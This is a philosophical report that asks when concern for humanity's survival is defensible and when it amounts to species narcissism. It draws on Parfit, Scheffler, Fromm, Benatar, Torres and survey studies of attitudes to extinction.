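# Concern for humanity's survival: when it is defensible and when it is species narcissism

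## Wanting oneself, one's family or one's species to survive

Most people want themselves and the people they love to go on living. Many also want the human species to continue long after anyone they could ever meet has died. Moral philosophers were late to discuss this last wish. Before the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, few people in the West believed that humanity could die out for good, and the possibility did not seem near until nuclear weapons were invented. Since then, philosophers have disagreed about whether the wish is reasonable or, as some suspect, a kind of species narcissism.

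*Personal concern* here means wanting oneself and particular people one loves to go on living. *Species-level concern* means wanting humanity to continue, beyond any wish about particular people. The two are easy to confuse, because almost anything that could end the species would also kill everyone a person cares about.

### Four losses in one catastrophe

Suppose Ana, a retired nurse with two grandchildren, hears that a virus will kill every human being within a month. She will die, along with her grandchildren, her friends and some eight billion people she has never met, and nobody will be born after that.

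Ana's own death and the deaths of her family and friends concern her personally. She feels for the eight billion what she would feel for the victims of an earthquake abroad, on a vastly larger scale. Only the absence of later generations has to do with the species, and it is hard to notice next to so many deaths. We can test whether Ana minds that absence by changing the story so that nobody dies early but no later generations follow, and asking whether she still regrets anything.

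Jonathan Schell's book on nuclear war, *The fate of the Earth* (1982), contains the classic comparison of mass death with extinction. Schell first imagines a war that kills billions but leaves a few million survivors on a habitable planet. The species survives and may one day recover its numbers. He then imagines a substance that sterilises everyone but does no other harm. Nobody dies early, but the world slowly empties and the species dies out. Schell concluded that the loss of future generations is separate from the loss of the people who die, and in a sense even greater.

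His sterility case is not quite clean, though. It shortens no lives, but it does hurt the living. People who wanted children cannot have them, the last old people have no young ones to nurse them, and everybody has to live with the knowledge of what is coming. *the end of the future*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, describes Schell's own argument that people's lives are richer for the assumption that others will follow them. Samuel Scheffler later built an infertility scenario around this effect. The reviewer thought none of Schell's justifications more than partly successful. Even if this one succeeds, it concerns a loss to people who already exist, so it has to be subtracted along with the deaths.

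In a purer case, everyone freely decides not to have children. They all have good company and good care to the end, and the last of them dies content at ninety. If Ana still thinks something has gone wrong, her remaining concern is for the species. If she doesn't, what she called concern for humanity was concern for people all along, and there is nothing wrong with that.

The remainder may also be a mixture. Ana might regret that so many good lives will go unlived or, more specifically, that there will be no more *human* lives. The sterility case cannot separate these regrets because nobody of any kind replaces humanity in it.

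### What a person wants and why she wants it

The *object* of a concern is what a person wants, and its *ground* is why she wants it. Suppose Ana sincerely wants humanity to continue because her two grandchildren will need doctors, teachers and friends, and perhaps some day children of their own. The object of her wish is the whole species, but its ground is her grandchildren, and without them she would not have the wish. Her concern is still personal, even though the species must survive to satisfy it. Concern for one person can likewise be grounded in concern for many, as when a health minister wants a particular virologist to survive because her vaccine would save millions.

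Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that some desires do not have anyone's happiness as their "object". A carpenter wants to succeed in making a good table. Making it may be her chief source of happiness, but it doesn't follow that she wants to make it for the sake of happiness. Similarly, a person can take comfort in the thought that there will be people in ten thousand years without wanting them to exist for the sake of that comfort.

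Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that all human progress would be lost, that humanity would have failed in its duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. Subtraction removes the suffering, but not necessarily the lost progress or the failed duty. Participants also tended to think extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering. But most of them had been picturing a catastrophe that kills everyone with a great deal of suffering, so the percentages combine all of Ana's losses.

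Grounds matter because they determine who has a reason to act. In philosophy, a reason to do something is a fact that counts in favour of doing it. In Parfit's plainest example, a person who wants to live, and who will die under a falling rock unless he moves, has a reason to move. A *partial* reason is one that someone has because of their own relationships, attachments or projects. A father has a reason to attend his daughter's school concert that his neighbour lacks, because she is his daughter. An *impartial* reason holds for anyone, whatever their relationships. If a cyclist is lying hurt in the road, anyone who comes past has a reason to call an ambulance.

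In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons for saving a whole species are partial, though its size makes it natural to assume they must be impartial. He thinks they will arise from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. If he is right, the reasons for keeping humanity going are more like the father's than the passer-by's, and a visitor from another planet with no human friends and no stake in any human project would lack them.

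A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake rather than for what it brings about. An evening with an old friend is worth having even if nothing comes of it, whereas a train ticket is valuable for the journey. If humanity has final value, its survival is worth something even if nobody's plans or comfort depend on it. That alone would not make the reasons for preserving it impartial. Friendship plausibly has final value, but Ana's friendship with her neighbour gives the two of them reasons that it doesn't give strangers.

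### Peace and two wars

The best-known argument that the loss of future generations outweighs the deaths takes up about a page at the very end of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He takes it as clear that each is worse than the one before. If one counts only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is ninety-nine times the difference between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to judge the first difference greater, but he thought the second was very much greater.

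His reason has to do with time. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Suppose that it is 5,000 years old and could last the full billion. If that whole history were a day, the part that has happened so far would be less than half a second. The survivors of the 99% war might still have the rest of the day ahead of them. (This assumes that they could rebuild, which is a question of fact and not of philosophy.)

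A long future isn't necessarily a valuable one. Parfit describes two groups who would agree with him about how bad extinction would be, but for very different reasons. Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, which extinction would drastically reduce. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that destroying mankind would be the greatest of all conceivable crimes. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world-wide community. They would see extinction as a tragedy because it would prevent the highest achievements, which would have come in later centuries.

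One reply to Parfit is that people who never exist cannot miss anything. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse *for* somebody, then the total war is worse than the 99% war only because of the extra deaths and whatever additional misery the last people feel. Parfit and his opponents disagree mainly about whether that premise is true, and no estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable will settle it. Earlier in the book, Parfit had argued from other cases that morality needs a principle about the quality and quantity of the lives people live, and not only about what is good or bad for those our acts affect. He also admitted that he had not found a satisfactory one.

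Even if one grants Parfit all of this, neither group's reason is about *Homo sapiens* in particular. They value happiness, science and justice, and humans matter to their reasoning as the beings who would enjoy or achieve these things. Parfit's conclusion holds even when every death is left out of the count, so it supports species-level concern. But if other beings would be as happy in our place, or do the science as well, much of the difference he saw between the two wars would disappear.

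Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put his comparison to the public, with 80% dead in place of 99%. They then asked those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order which step was the greater. Only 23% in the British sample and 19% in the American one chose the step to total extinction. Separate groups read altered versions:

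| Version of the story | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People die, with a reminder that humanity could otherwise have a long future | 50% | 39% |

The sterility version in effect removes the immediate deaths from the scenario. It doubled the British share. The American rise was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), so the effect is less secure than the British result alone would suggest. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra result fits that explanation, because participants were more willing to think about the survival of a species when they felt less for its members.

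The low figures do not show that most people lack concern for the species, because the question was about which step is greater. A person may mourn the species and still think it a greater step for 80% of humanity to die, or to lose the chance of having children, than for the remaining 20% to follow.

### What "extinction" can mean

So far in this report, "extinction" has meant that humans disappear and nothing replaces them, but Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes several outcomes that go by that name. The article is a polemic against the ambitions of certain technologists, but one can use its definitions without accepting the polemic.

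*Successor beings* are beings that take humanity's place, whether modified descendants, copied minds or artificial minds. *Terminal extinction* occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever, whether or not successor beings follow. *Final extinction* is terminal extinction that leaves no successor beings. *Normative extinction* occurs if there are successor beings but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

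Suppose genetic engineering produces a new species within a generation or two, and the last unmodified humans then die out. That is terminal extinction but not final extinction. In an example Torres takes from the debate about artificial intelligence, a machine built to make paperclips kills everyone and carries on making paperclips. This is also terminal but not final, since the machine is a kind of successor, though most people would call it normative extinction as well. If the successors were intelligent machines with no experiences, anyone who believes that nothing has value without consciousness would think the result no better than final extinction. Whether an extinction is normative therefore depends on the standard one applies to successors, whereas whether it is terminal or final is a matter of fact once it is clear who counts as a successor.

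The vocabulary has shifted. In the comments under *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a 2021 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Torres used "terminal extinction" for a case in which humanity leaves no successors, which the 2023 article would call final. The meaning of "humanity" also varies. According to the paper *‘Humanity’*, whether and how we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which depends on what we value about humans. Two people can both say they oppose human extinction even if one wants *Homo sapiens* preserved and the other would happily see it replaced by the right successors.

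Torres also distinguishes *going extinct*, the process of dying out, from *being extinct*, the state in which there are no more humans. Dying out from the virus that frightens Ana would be a terrible process, whatever one thinks of the state that follows. In the world where people freely and contentedly stop having children, little is wrong with the process, so any objection has to be to the state. Parfit's case against the total war is also mostly an objection to being extinct.

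One question is what, if anything, the wish for humanity to survive adds to care for oneself, for the people one loves and for strangers. Another is whether it could be justified by some value in humanity itself, by the good that humans would go on to enjoy or achieve, or simply by the fact that the species is ours. The last is how time affects the answer. Handfield thinks that any impartial reasons for prolonging the species are liable to reverse with time, and will probably end up favouring a quicker end. Most people would be appalled to learn that successor beings will replace humanity next year, but it is much less clear that they should feel the same about a replacement in a thousand or a million years.

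## What would make concern for the species narcissistic

Wanting humanity to continue simply because it is our own species may seem vain. *Species narcissism* is concern for the species that rests on an inflated view of its importance or on attachment to its image, and that no facts about others could change. Psychoanalysis popularized both the word "narcissism" and the idea that humanity as a whole might suffer from it.

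### Freud's three blows

Freud's *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1920), first published in German in 1917, begins with the individual. Freud believed that a newborn directs all its love at itself and only later extends some of it to other people. He called this self-directed love narcissism, after the young man in Greek myth who fell in love with his own image. He thought that adults never lose it entirely and that love can return from other people to the self, much as an amoeba extends parts of its body and draws them back in.

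Freud then moves, within one sentence, from individuals to "mankind's self-love", which he thought science had wounded three times. People once believed that the Earth was at the centre of the universe and took this as a sign that they were its lords, until Copernicus argued that the Earth orbits the Sun. They denied that animals could reason and claimed divine descent, until Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals. The third wound came from psychoanalysis, which held that much of mental life is unconscious and that people therefore do not control their own minds.

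Freud's list of blows to human self-love is uneven. Copernicus and Darwin upset beliefs about mankind's rank, whereas Freud's own theory concerns each person's self-control, and one could accept it while still thinking humanity the summit of creation. The list also places Freud beside Copernicus and Darwin, and Turner (2019), in *The Illusions of Consciousness and the Prospect of Human Extinction*, sees an element of self-promotion in this. Freud even used wounded self-love to explain why people resisted psychoanalysis. This kind of argument is risky because it lets one diagnose critics instead of addressing their objections, and someone who says that human extinction would be terrible can be treated the same way.

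None of the three blows has much to do with survival. A medieval astronomer could believe the Earth was at the centre of the universe and still calmly expect the world to end on Judgement Day. Ana, the retired nurse, can accept everything Copernicus, Darwin and Freud taught and still want humanity to continue. Freud's history suggests how long a flattering belief can last. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves round the Sun, about eighteen hundred years before Copernicus. But flattery was not the only reason for the delay, as Freud admitted, since nobody can feel the Earth move.

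### Fromm on pride in a group

In *Bemerkungen zum Problem des Narzissmus*, a 1963 lecture, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm (2022) called narcissism one of Freud's deepest discoveries. He described narcissists as people whose interest never really leaves themselves. In one of his examples, a patient phones a doctor and asks to come at once. When the doctor has no time until next week, the patient objects, "But I live only five minutes away," and can't grasp that living nearby doesn't free up the doctor's time.

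The lecture drew on notes for *The Heart of Man* (1964), in which Fromm extended the idea to groups. In his account, narcissists value a thing because it is theirs, not because they have judged its merits, and a whole nation can do the same. Before the First World War, Fromm claims, official French strategy held that French soldiers were so brave and so keen to attack that they hardly needed heavy artillery or machine guns. German machine guns then killed hundreds of thousands of them.

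Group narcissism is harder to spot than individual narcissism. Fromm imagines a man who says that he and his family are the most admirable people in the world and that everybody else is dirty, stupid and dishonest. Most listeners would think him unbalanced. If he said the same of his nation to a crowd of compatriots, many of them would praise his patriotism, though foreigners would notice the insult. Narcissism about the species is even harder to spot, because everyone who hears a speech praising humanity belongs to the group it flatters.

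Fromm thought group narcissism could be useful, because a group survives partly through its members considering it at least as important as their own lives. He called narcissism benign if it concerns something people make or do, and malignant if it concerns something they merely have, such as good looks, wealth or white skin. A proud carpenter has to pay attention to the wood, and he can see that other carpenters also make good tables. Pride in being white has no such check. By this standard, pride in having wiped out smallpox is safer than pride in being human.

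Fromm recommended something close to species narcissism as a remedy for nationalism. Ideally, he thought, people would overcome their narcissism altogether. Short of that, he wanted them to direct it toward the whole human race instead of one nation or political system, taking pride in what all of mankind had achieved together, such as the defeat of hunger and disease. In the early 1960s, the Cold War and the threat of nuclear war had led him to place all his hopes in a revival of humanism (Funk, 2025).

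Identifying with all of humanity is a sensible remedy if the danger comes from rivalry between nations, because it leaves no human foreigners to despise. But it still excludes animals, and it would exclude successor beings. Turner blames a "universalized narcissism" for the damage people do to the natural world, and asks why they react to that damage only when their own survival is at risk. "Only" is too sweeping, since people also protect whales and orchids they could easily live without, though pride in the human race would not give them a reason to do so.

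The historian Christopher Lasch, in *The Narcissistic Personality of Our Time*, accused Fromm of dressing up "moralistic platitudes in psychiatric garb" and of stretching the word "narcissism" to cover every kind of vanity and group prejudice. This is a fair complaint about clinical language, since overrating humanity does not imply a disorder. But exaggerated admiration for one's own group can be a fault without being an illness, and psychologists have since found a way to measure it.

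### Measuring narcissism about a group

In *Collective Narcissism and its Social Consequences* (2009), Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and colleagues defined collective narcissism as an emotional investment in an unrealistic belief about the greatness of one's group. To build a questionnaire, they took statements from existing tests of individual narcissism and replaced the self with the group. The demand for "the respect that is due to me", for example, became "I insist upon my group getting the respect that is due to it". Their first pool of 23 statements also included "I will never be satisfied until my group gets all it deserves" and "Not many people seem to fully understand the importance of my group". In the final version, respondents rate their agreement with nine statements on a six-point scale.

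In the first study, conducted in late 2005 during the Iraq war, 263 American students answered with their country in mind. Students who scored higher were readier to support military aggression and less willing to forgive other groups for past wrongs. How strongly a student identified with the country did not independently predict either attitude. Scores were practically uncorrelated with personal self-esteem (r = .002), although the researchers measured self-esteem with a single question. Since the students answered everything in one sitting, the study cannot show that the narcissism caused these attitudes.

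People can also be satisfied with their group, meaning that they are glad to belong to it and don't need outsiders to agree that it is exceptional. Federico (2022), in *Collective Narcissism as a Basis for Nationalism*, found that collective narcissism in Poland was associated with more nationalism, while satisfaction with the nation was associated with less once the analysis held collective narcissism constant. Golec de Zavala (2019) explains that collective narcissists want their group to stand out favourably from others and worry that something threatens this.

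It is unclear whether anyone has used the scale with humanity as the group. The original studies dealt mainly with nations and ethnic groups. Golec de Zavala and Keenan report that when participants in one study could choose a group, they named groups such as their nation, religion, school, university or social class.

Replacing "my group" with "humanity" would not be enough, because many of the statements assume that other groups fail to show proper respect, and no other group is in a position to give humanity its due or withhold it. A version for the species would need different questions, perhaps about how people would feel if they learned that beings on another planet write better music. Those who took the news as an insult would resemble the people Freud described, whose pride was hurt when they learned that they were related to apes.

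### Benatar's charge

The philosopher David Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. He attributes regret at the prospect of a world without humans either to arrogance, because it assumes that our presence makes the world better, or to misplaced sentimentality. He also suspects self-importance in the objection that such a world would lack beings who can reason and act morally, since humans who raise it are prizing a world that contains creatures like themselves.

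Benatar's main argument is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If so, people who never exist are spared all the pain of life and are not deprived of its pleasures. He also draws on psychological research to argue that people systematically overestimate the quality of their lives.

If both arguments succeed, people who think that humans make the world better are wrong, but not necessarily arrogant. A geologist who misjudges the age of a rock is arrogant only if she refuses to look at better evidence. If the arguments fail, and the world is better for containing human lives, most of which are good, then the people he accuses are right. In either case, he needs separate evidence about *how* people hold the belief to show that they are arrogant.

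Some respondents in the survey by Coleman and colleagues were thinking of a duty to protect future generations. Benatar would tell them that the best protection is not to create those generations. Perhaps they are mistaken about the duty, but their concern seems neither arrogant nor sentimental.

The two accusations are still useful because they describe different faults. An arrogant person overestimates humanity's importance, while a sentimental person may not make that mistake and may just be fond of the idea of there being humans.

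### Egoism, speciesism and attachment

Egoists look after their own good and care little about anyone else's. In *The Heart of Man*, Fromm distinguishes them from narcissists because even an extreme egotist need not overrate himself or be blind to reality. Funk (2021) quotes his claim that the selfish person loves himself "too little". A woman who wants humans to exist in ten thousand years will gain nothing if they do, so her wish may be narcissistic, but it is not selfish in the ordinary sense.

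The charge of speciesism is that people wrongly discount the interests of animals merely because they belong to another species. This also differs from species narcissism, because a person can treat pigs as things without caring whether any humans will exist in the year 3000.

Ordinary attachment is the kind of concern that is easiest to mistake for narcissism. Suppose a woman loves the village she grew up in but doesn't claim it is better than the next one. She hopes it will still be there in a century, and she would grieve if it were flooded for a reservoir. But if a city badly needed the water and the villagers had good homes to go to, she could accept the decision while still grieving. People can love humanity in the same way, because it is where they come from.

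### Four marks of species narcissism

The following four marks are this report's own proposal. They draw on Fromm, Benatar and the work on collective narcissism, but none of these authors offers them as a test.

- *An inflated claim to importance.* The person thinks that humanity matters far more than they have any reason to believe, for instance that the universe would be pointless without it.
- *Attachment to the species' image or name instead of anyone's good.* The person wants there to be something called humanity, whether or not this is good for the humans concerned or for anyone else.
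- *Immunity to facts.* Nothing the person could learn about the costs of survival, or about the beings that might replace us, would change what they want.
- *Disregard of other beings' claims.* The person gives no weight, or almost none, to what human survival would do to others.

Concern for the species is narcissistic only if no evidence would change it. A person who overrates humanity but would listen to evidence has made a correctable mistake. Since people can be stubborn about anything, this immunity to evidence must also come with an inflated claim about humanity or an attachment to its image. Disregard for those outside the species usually follows and is often the easiest sign for an outsider to see, but it isn't required, because a species narcissist could exist in a universe that contained only humans.

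The inflated claim is usually a claim to *absolute importance*, meaning importance from no particular point of view. The philosopher Bernard Williams contrasted this with importance to us. Ana can say that nothing matters more to her than her grandchildren without inflating their importance, but she would be inflating it if she said that they mattered more to the universe than other children do.

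What a loving person wants for someone depends on the facts, even if the love itself does not. A mother does not stop loving her son when she learns that he is a thief. But if he were dying in great pain and begged the doctors to stop treating him, she might well come to want that too, out of love. A species narcissist would keep demanding that humanity survive, whatever happened to the people who had to live through it.

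### Three people

Viktor wants humans to survive whatever the consequences. He imagines a future in which every human is in such pain that they wish they had never been born, with no hope of improvement, and he still wants it to happen. He cannot want this for the sake of the people who will live then. He is attached to the existence of the species as such, and no amount of suffering would change his mind. That makes him a species narcissist, even if he claims no special importance for humanity and the only beings whose claims he ignores are human.

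Viktor's case would be different if he expected the misery to end after three generations and good lives to follow. He would be gambling with other people's lives, perhaps cruelly, but he would have somebody's good in mind, and he could change his view if he learned that the later lives would be bad too. Benatar might say that most of us are more like Viktor than we realise, because ordinary human lives are already much worse than we think. But people who would stop wanting humanity to continue if they were convinced of this are at worst mistaken about how good human lives are, not narcissistic.

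Ingrid is one of the last humans. She and her few companions are old and well cared for, and their ship is circling a planet where a billion non-human people live, with families, cities and music. She could start a colony of forty humans from stored embryos, but only by first poisoning everyone on the planet. She poisons them, even though no living human would lose anything if she left them alone.

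Ingrid cannot have acted because good lives are worth having, since she ended a billion of them to begin forty. Loyalty does not justify what she did either. Most of us think that a father may rescue his own daughter before a stranger's, but he may not kill a street full of strangers so that he can have another daughter. We can therefore condemn Ingrid without deciding whether loyalty to one's species is a prejudice. If nothing about the inhabitants could have stopped her, and she only wanted humanity's name to go on, then she is a species narcissist too, and far more dangerous than Viktor if he never acts on his wishes.

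When Marta, a cellist, thinks about human extinction, she grieves that nobody will play Bach. She makes no claim about humanity's importance, though Benatar would probably call her grief sentimental. She thinks the cello suites are wonderful, which isn't vain, since she didn't write them. She also wouldn't want people to live in misery so that the playing could continue.

One way to test Marta's concern is to ask how she would react if successor beings took up the cello. If she would be delighted, then she loves the music, and humans matter to that love as the ones who play it. She might instead suspect that the new players would miss something because they do not breathe or grow old as we do. She could be wrong, but she could check by listening to them. If they played with as much understanding as any human cellist and Marta still insisted that it did not count, she would begin to look like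 a narcissist. Even then, she might only be sad, as the woman is about her drowned village, and she need not demand that anyone do anything about it.

### When a concern begins in vanity

Suppose Ana first became interested in the distant future out of vanity. As a girl she liked to imagine people in the year 3000 reading her diaries. She no longer expects readers, but she is still interested in those people and now wants them to have good lives. If she would want this just as much if her diaries were burnt, vanity explains how her concern began but not why she has it today.

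Many respectable concerns have a similar origin. Fromm thought that parents love a small child to a considerable extent as an extension of themselves, but the child's need for food still gives them an excellent reason to feed it. He also thought that nature gave people narcissism because without it they would lack the energy to defend themselves and stay alive. If he was right, everyone's wish to survive has a partly narcissistic origin, but people still have good reason to protect themselves from danger.

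An origin can, however, count against a *belief*. If people would think humanity supremely important because the thought is pleasant, whether or not it was true, then their thinking so is poor evidence that it is true, and they need other evidence. But a suspicious origin doesn't show that a belief is false. It was flattering to believe that the Earth stood at the centre of the universe, but astronomers still needed evidence to refute it.

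## How much of the wish for a human future is personal

If Ana wanted humanity to continue only for her grandchildren's sake, her concern was still personal. Personal concern may extend well beyond grandchildren. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that people rely on strangers being born long after their own deaths, because much of what they do now would otherwise stop seeming worthwhile. If he is right, a wish that looks like devotion to the species may partly be a wish for one's own life to remain meaningful.

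### An asteroid thirty days after your death

Scheffler asked his audience to imagine that they would live to a normal age, but that a giant asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died. The "afterlife" of his title is the life that other people go on living after one's own death, which the asteroid would end without shortening one's own life.

Scheffler thought few people would say the collision didn't matter to them because they would not be there to see it. He took this to mean that people care about more than their own experiences. Being upset by the news is itself an experience, but the news would upset them only because the Earth's survival already mattered to them. He also doubted that many would stop to work out whether the news was good on balance, even though the asteroid would end torture and oppression as well as love and friendship.

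Scheffler then asked what people would go on doing. Cancer researchers would have less reason to continue, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would benefit patients for only a few years. Engineers who try to make buildings safe in earthquakes would be in much the same position, and so would anyone who works to keep a tradition alive. Novelists would soon have no readers. Fewer people would want children who were going to die within a month of their parents. The pursuit of comfort and pleasure would probably suffer least, though Scheffler wasn't sure even of that.

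Researchers would, unsurprisingly, give up looking for a cure if they knew humanity would end before they could find it. Yet researchers today happily work towards cures they do not expect to live to see. Scheffler was interested in this difference between how they respond to the certainty of their own deaths and how they would respond to the end of everyone else.

The asteroid also kills your children and friends, and their deaths would horrify you even if the rest of humanity survived. Scheffler attributes part of the horror to losing the people who give us a place in the future and make it seem "more like a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers. That concern is personal, and we can't tell from the story how much of the dismay it accounts for.

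### A world without births

Scheffler therefore added a second story, taken from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*. No woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years, and people have stopped hoping that anyone will. Unlike in the asteroid story, everyone already alive can live out a normal life. The only losses are the people who would have been born later and the groups and traditions they would have carried on.

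In the novel, people sink into apathy all the same, and suicides rise. The narrator, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music and wine but seldom manages it, and the government opens pornography shops because people are losing interest even in sex. James invented this, and Scheffler admitted that he was speculating too. He needed only the central idea, which he called the *afterlife conjecture*: people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

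Not everything would lose its point. Someone in agony would still want the pain to stop. Friends would still need one another, perhaps more than before, although friendships usually depend on outside interests, and some of those might have lost their appeal. A game of Monopoly would have as much point as it does now.

The conjecture is about how people would feel, but Scheffler thought it also revealed something they already believe. Suppose an all-powerful being offered people in the infertile world a choice between restoring births and giving everyone a drug that made them falsely believe in a human future. Either would bring back their enthusiasm. He expected people to think the drug much worse, because their enthusiasm would then be based on a mistake. They take the value of their work to depend on there actually being a future, not only on their believing in one.

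They could be wrong about that. Scheffler found it implausible that cancer research would keep its value in an infertile world, but he was less sure about a historian's research on the Bulgarian army.

### From needing strangers to caring about them more

Scheffler's most striking claim is that the existence of people we will never know matters more to us, in certain respects, than our own survival or even the survival of the people we love. The argument runs roughly as follows:

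1. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long. People know this, and most of them still find plenty of things worth doing. World leaders hold no crisis meetings about it.
2. In the infertile world, everyone alive would also die at the usual time. The only difference is that nobody would follow them.
3. People would regard the infertile world as a catastrophe and lose confidence in much of what they did.
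4. Therefore, in these respects, it matters more to us that future people come to exist than that we and those we love survive.

The qualification "in these respects" is important because Scheffler did not infer from his two stories that people try harder to save humanity than to save themselves. A man may be terrified of dying and never think about the year 2200, yet still need humanity to exist then in order to stay interested in his work.

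One could accept the third step but explain it differently. The people in the novel grew up expecting a human future and then lost it, whereas we have always known that we would die. Scheffler replied that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably never have developed the confidence we have. He offered no evidence for this, and it isn't obvious, since people who grow up expecting little often manage quite well.

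Scheffler had a better answer to the worry about old age. If everyone became infertile, the last generation would have nobody younger to grow their food or nurse them, so everyone would have a selfish reason to dread infertility. He granted this, and then imagined robots that would keep the last people comfortable. If people dreaded infertility only because they feared going without care, then with the robots they would be as calm about the end of humanity as they now are about their own deaths. Scheffler found that impossible to believe, and many readers will probably agree.

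### Apples and oranges

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, grants that the infertile world would be a catastrophe but objects that it contains two losses. Everyone alive will die *and* nobody will follow them, and the people in the story are reacting to both. Scheffler compares this with our world, where everyone alive will die but others will follow. He doesn't compare it with a world where the living go on living but nobody follows, so he cannot tell which loss is worse.

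Hiller imagines someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If the apples rot, she can survive on the oranges, but if she then loses the oranges, she dies. That doesn't make the oranges worth more than the apples, because she could have lost them in the opposite order. Either fruit alone can keep her alive, so the value of having both is not the sum of two separate values.

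Our own survival and humanity's might be partial substitutes in the same way. Hiller gives invented values to three of the four possible worlds. The remaining one, where the living go on and nobody follows, could have almost any value:

| World | If the two values simply add up | If each can largely replace the other |
|---|---|---|
| The living go on indefinitely, and new generations follow | 11,000 | 11,000 |
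| The living die, and new generations follow (our world) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The living go on indefinitely, and nobody follows | 1,100 | 10,500 |
| The living die, and nobody follows (the infertile world) | 100 | 100 |

Both columns are consistent with everything in Scheffler's argument. In both, our mortality is a bearable loss of 1,000, and infertility is a catastrophic further loss of 9,900. But new generations matter far more than our own survival in the left-hand column and slightly less in the right-hand one.

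Hiller suspects that many people, if not most, would choose indefinitely long lives for those now living over ordinary lifespans followed by new generations. He admits this is armchair speculation. Even the opposite choice would not settle how personal the wish for a human future is, since some people might turn down an endless life only because they thought it would become tedious.

Hiller thinks it matters what we would want if we could live indefinitely, even though nobody will, because Scheffler claims to have uncovered what people care about deep down. Deep down, Hiller argues, people may care much less about future generations than about the people alive now. That may be true, but a second-best thing can matter enormously to people who can't have the best. Hiller's objection therefore defeats the claim that future people matter *more* to us than we do, but not the claim that, given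 that we are going to die, we would find their absence dreadful.

Scheffler also imagines a choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, and living longer as the only human being on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation. He warned against calling this altruism, because he would rather die than live alone anyway. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a variant to him in which the longer life lasts into old age and humanity dies out when you do. Someone who still chose the earlier death could not be doing so to avoid loneliness.

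However, Ana might be trying to save the billions who would otherwise die with her. To isolate her concern for later generations, we would have to change the story so that she can live a long life only if everyone becomes infertile, with robots to look after them. We could then ask how many years of her life she would give up to prevent the infertility. If she would give up five but not thirty, we would know more about how strong her concern is than we can learn from a story in which she loses everything at once.

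Mark Johnston, in an essay on Scheffler's lectures for the Boston Review, complains that the stories are also unequally vivid. We picture the end of humanity in detail, but the deaths of the people we love are only implied by everyone dying. He suggests picturing both. In his example, everyone you care about is in a prison that bombs will destroy in an hour. You can get them out, and they will live to a normal age, but after they die a doomsday device will wipe out humanity.

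Even this example isn't quite fair, because your friends are so few that a little benevolence towards everybody else could determine your reaction. So Johnston imagines that your own people are half of humanity and infertile, and that if they die now, the other half will repopulate the Earth, but only for a few generations. He no longer knows how he would react to this case. He thinks examples of this kind stop producing clear reactions at about the point where they become fair.

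### Projects for mortals

Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, disputes the first step of the argument. Knowing that we will die does not spoil our projects, but that is because we chose them knowing it. We write wills and join research programmes that will outlast us. The proper comparison with sudden infertility would be immortals who had chosen their projects expecting to live forever and then learned that they would die. An immortal who had set out to record the extinction of every star would have to give up. We can only guess what other projects immortals would have, but there is no reason to expect them to take the news calmly.

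A more familiar comparison is a woman who learns that she has six months to live. She has always known that she would die, but the news may still wreck her plans. Johnston makes a related point about love. We love people as mortals, but we don't think of the species as having a natural lifespan, so its end would shock us in a way that a grandmother's death at ninety does not. That shock doesn't mean that we care more about strangers than about our grandmothers.

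Altshuler also argues that humanity's future matters to us because we want to leave traces of ourselves, such as children, paintings or other people's memories. He borrows Parfit's idea that survival is a matter of degree. For Parfit, a person survives through links between earlier and later experiences, such as remembering a day at the beach or carrying out an old intention. Death breaks the most direct links, but others remain if people remember the person or follow her advice. On this view, a dead author survives to a small degree through her readers, and the collective afterlife is a modest version of the personal one. Even someone who rejects the metaphysics can admit that people often behave as if it were true.

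This describes Ana well as a girl, when she imagined people in the year 3000 reading her diaries, but it does not describe everyone. Suppose a researcher can choose between a cure from her own laboratory in fifty years and a cure from a rival's in ten. If she mainly wants to live on through her work, she will prefer her own cure, even though patients would have to wait forty more years. Most researchers, one hopes, would be ashamed of that preference. Altshuler allows that people may have other reasons for valuing the future. He even thinks that in an infertile world we might want to preserve other species as the next best thing, although they could not remember us.

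In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) had earlier compared concern for successors with the ordinary desire for children, through whom people leave behind something they value. Humanity is bound to die out eventually, and he argued that from an impersonal point of view it makes no difference when this happens. Parfit would have disagreed. But Lenman, as Scheffler summarises him, thought that people still have good "generation-centred reasons" to prefer that extinction come later.

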